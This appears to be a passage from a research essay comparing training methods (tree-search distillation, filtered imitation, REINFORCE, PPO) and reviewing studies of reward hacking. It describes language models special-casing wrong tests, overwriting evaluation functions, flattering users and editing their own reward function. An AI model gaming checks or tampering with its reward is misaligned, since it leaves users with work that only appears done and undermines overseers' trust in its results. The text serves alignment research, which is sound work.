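The trial-and-error agent packed much of the volume but seldom finished, as expected if it had learned to pursue volume. The distilled system's value targets count only completed tasks, so the proxy affects them only by influencing which plans the search explores. But a trial-and-error agent that aimed to finish and lacked the skill would get similar results. In shelf packing, the trial-and-error agent also found far fewer successful plans during training than the distilled system (an average of 139, against 463), though in stacking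 it found somewhat more (46, against 34). To separate aim from skill, the experimenters would need to bring both agents to the same success rate, then give each a choice between packing more volume now and keeping room for the last object.

The split between the networks would also allow a more direct reward-change test than any AlphaZero-style system does. The stacking tasks use the same object layouts as the shelf tasks, but the researchers trained separate networks for each. They could instead freeze the shelf-packing policy and train only a new value function, such as one that counts a task as successful only if the lower half of the shelf stays empty. If the robot met the new goal, its old aim must have been almost entirely in the value function. If it kept filling the lower half because the policy proposed nothing else, the policy would have learned some of the old aim.

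On a real robot, the distilled system completed two of three shelf-packing trials and one of three trials loading dishes onto a tray. The policy it started from completed none. In the tray task, the value function gave higher scores to placing cups at the edge, which left room for the plates. The robot only had to compare the scores of the placements available at that moment to make a choice that looks like foresight.

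### Filtered imitation

Language-model researchers also use the term "expert iteration" for a simpler procedure in which they sample many answers, keep the best, train the model on them and repeat. Filtered imitation is a clearer name for it. The original version in Hex searched over continuations from each position, whereas filtered imitation evaluates only complete answers.

That makes it closer to trial and error than to AlphaZero. If a filter either keeps or rejects each answer *y*, the first training step follows, up to a constant factor, the average direction

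$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big], \qquad R(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{kept}\\ 0 & \text{rejected}\end{cases}$$

At the start of a round, filtered imitation makes the same update as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0. The two methods diverge later in the round because filtered imitation keeps training on answers from the old model. Keeping only one correct answer from ten attempts at each question also gives hard questions more weight. If the model answers one question correctly 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, REINFORCE reinforces correct answers to the easy question nine times as often. With ten attempts at each, the hard question has a 65% chance of getting at least one correct answer and the easy one is almost certain to get one, so the ratio falls to about 1.5.

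Like REINFORCE, filtered imitation credits everything in a successful attempt. In a language model's answer, that includes the reasoning written before the solution, even if the solution didn't depend on it.

### Correct answers that taught a model to cheat

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a study mentored by Alex Turner, shows how much this can matter. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by cheating, writing code that treated the wrong case as an exception. A system prompt encouraged this, and the model cheated 28% of the time.

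The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem, kept honest ones and checked them by hand, removing two or three cheating answers that an automated judge had missed, which left 146 examples. They trained the model on these answers but deleted the prompt that had encouraged cheating, a step they call re-contextualization. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before training. When they kept the prompt in the training data, the same sort of training reduced cheating.

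Their explanation is that the training reinforced the reasoning as well as the answers. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one passage, the model considered working around the wrong expectations, then decided to write the correct code first. With the prompt removed, training taught the model to start thinking about the tests unprompted, and on new problems that thinking sometimes ended in cheating.

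Hidden traits can also pass between models that share a base model, as in the distillation experiments by Prasanna and colleagues. To check for this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. But in every model, deleting the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. A hidden trait specific to GPT-4o-mini therefore can't explain the whole effect, though it may explain why the effect was strongest in that model.

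A commenter suggested that the filter was responsible. If it had removed the problems where models tend to cheat, talking about the tests might be the closest thing to cheating in the problems that remained, and training would reinforce it. The researchers replied that ten samples often included an honest answer, even for problems with high rates of cheating. A problem with a 90% cheating rate, for example, would stay in the dataset 65% of the time. They agreed that it would be valuable to train on the answers without the reasoning, which would test their explanation more directly.

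Turner counts the result as support for the view in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Another commenter separated two claims. The experiment supports the first, that training on a written line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common. It doesn't establish the stronger claim, that training strengthens whatever internal computation produced the answer, because the update could make the same words more likely through a different computation.

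The researchers also report that training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on answers that all cheated. But the ordinary training kept the prompt, so it may have taught the model to cheat only when told to, which makes the comparison less striking. The researchers are almost certain that re-contextualization is not why leading models cheat today.

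### What carries over to tree search

The result doesn't apply directly to AlphaZero, whose search targets contain no written reasoning for training to reinforce.

Distillation with text that encourages cheating is more relevant to Molfetta and colleagues' self-distillation, which also trains a model to behave without some extra text as it does with it. In their method, the text describes a search. The student can learn any change the text causes in the model's behaviour, including changes unrelated to the chosen move. Text about a Connect Four move seems unlikely to give the student a harmful disposition, but checking that every move in the text is legal wouldn't reveal one.

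*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) generates answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains models on them as if the prompts had permitted it. This kept models from learning to write special-case code to pass incorrect tests, overwrite evaluation functions, or flatter users, even though the training signal mistakenly rewarded such behaviour. So what a model learns to pursue can depend on both the context in which it produces its answers and which answers earn reward.

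### Filtered imitation and policy gradients

If filtered imitation and trial and error start with the same kind of update, they might also lead to similar aims. The main difference is that filtered imitation discards failures, while PPO, the policy-gradient method behind the CoinRun agent, makes worse-than-expected answers less likely. Both methods reinforce a cheat that earns high reward. If a filter catches the cheat, PPO makes the model less likely to cheat, whereas filtered imitation only removes the example from the training data.

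The most serious form of cheating in this research is reward tampering, in which a model changes the program that computes its reward. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) cites earlier work showing that reinforcement learning on a series of tasks with exploitable flaws could lead models to edit their own reward function. The study found that GPT-4o, o1-preview and two smaller models could learn to exploit such flaws without that training, by reflecting on earlier attempts and trying again. The researchers also used this process to produce highly rewarded answers for expert iteration. A filter based only on reward will keep exploits along with honest successes, so a more resourceful search for answers can make the training data worse.

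EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. After supervised fine-tuning on examples of some exploits, they used new ones more often only when explicitly asked to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized from such examples much more readily. Because model families differed so much under the same kind of training, comparing filtered imitation with PPO would reveal little about the methods unless both started from the same model and had found the same exploits.
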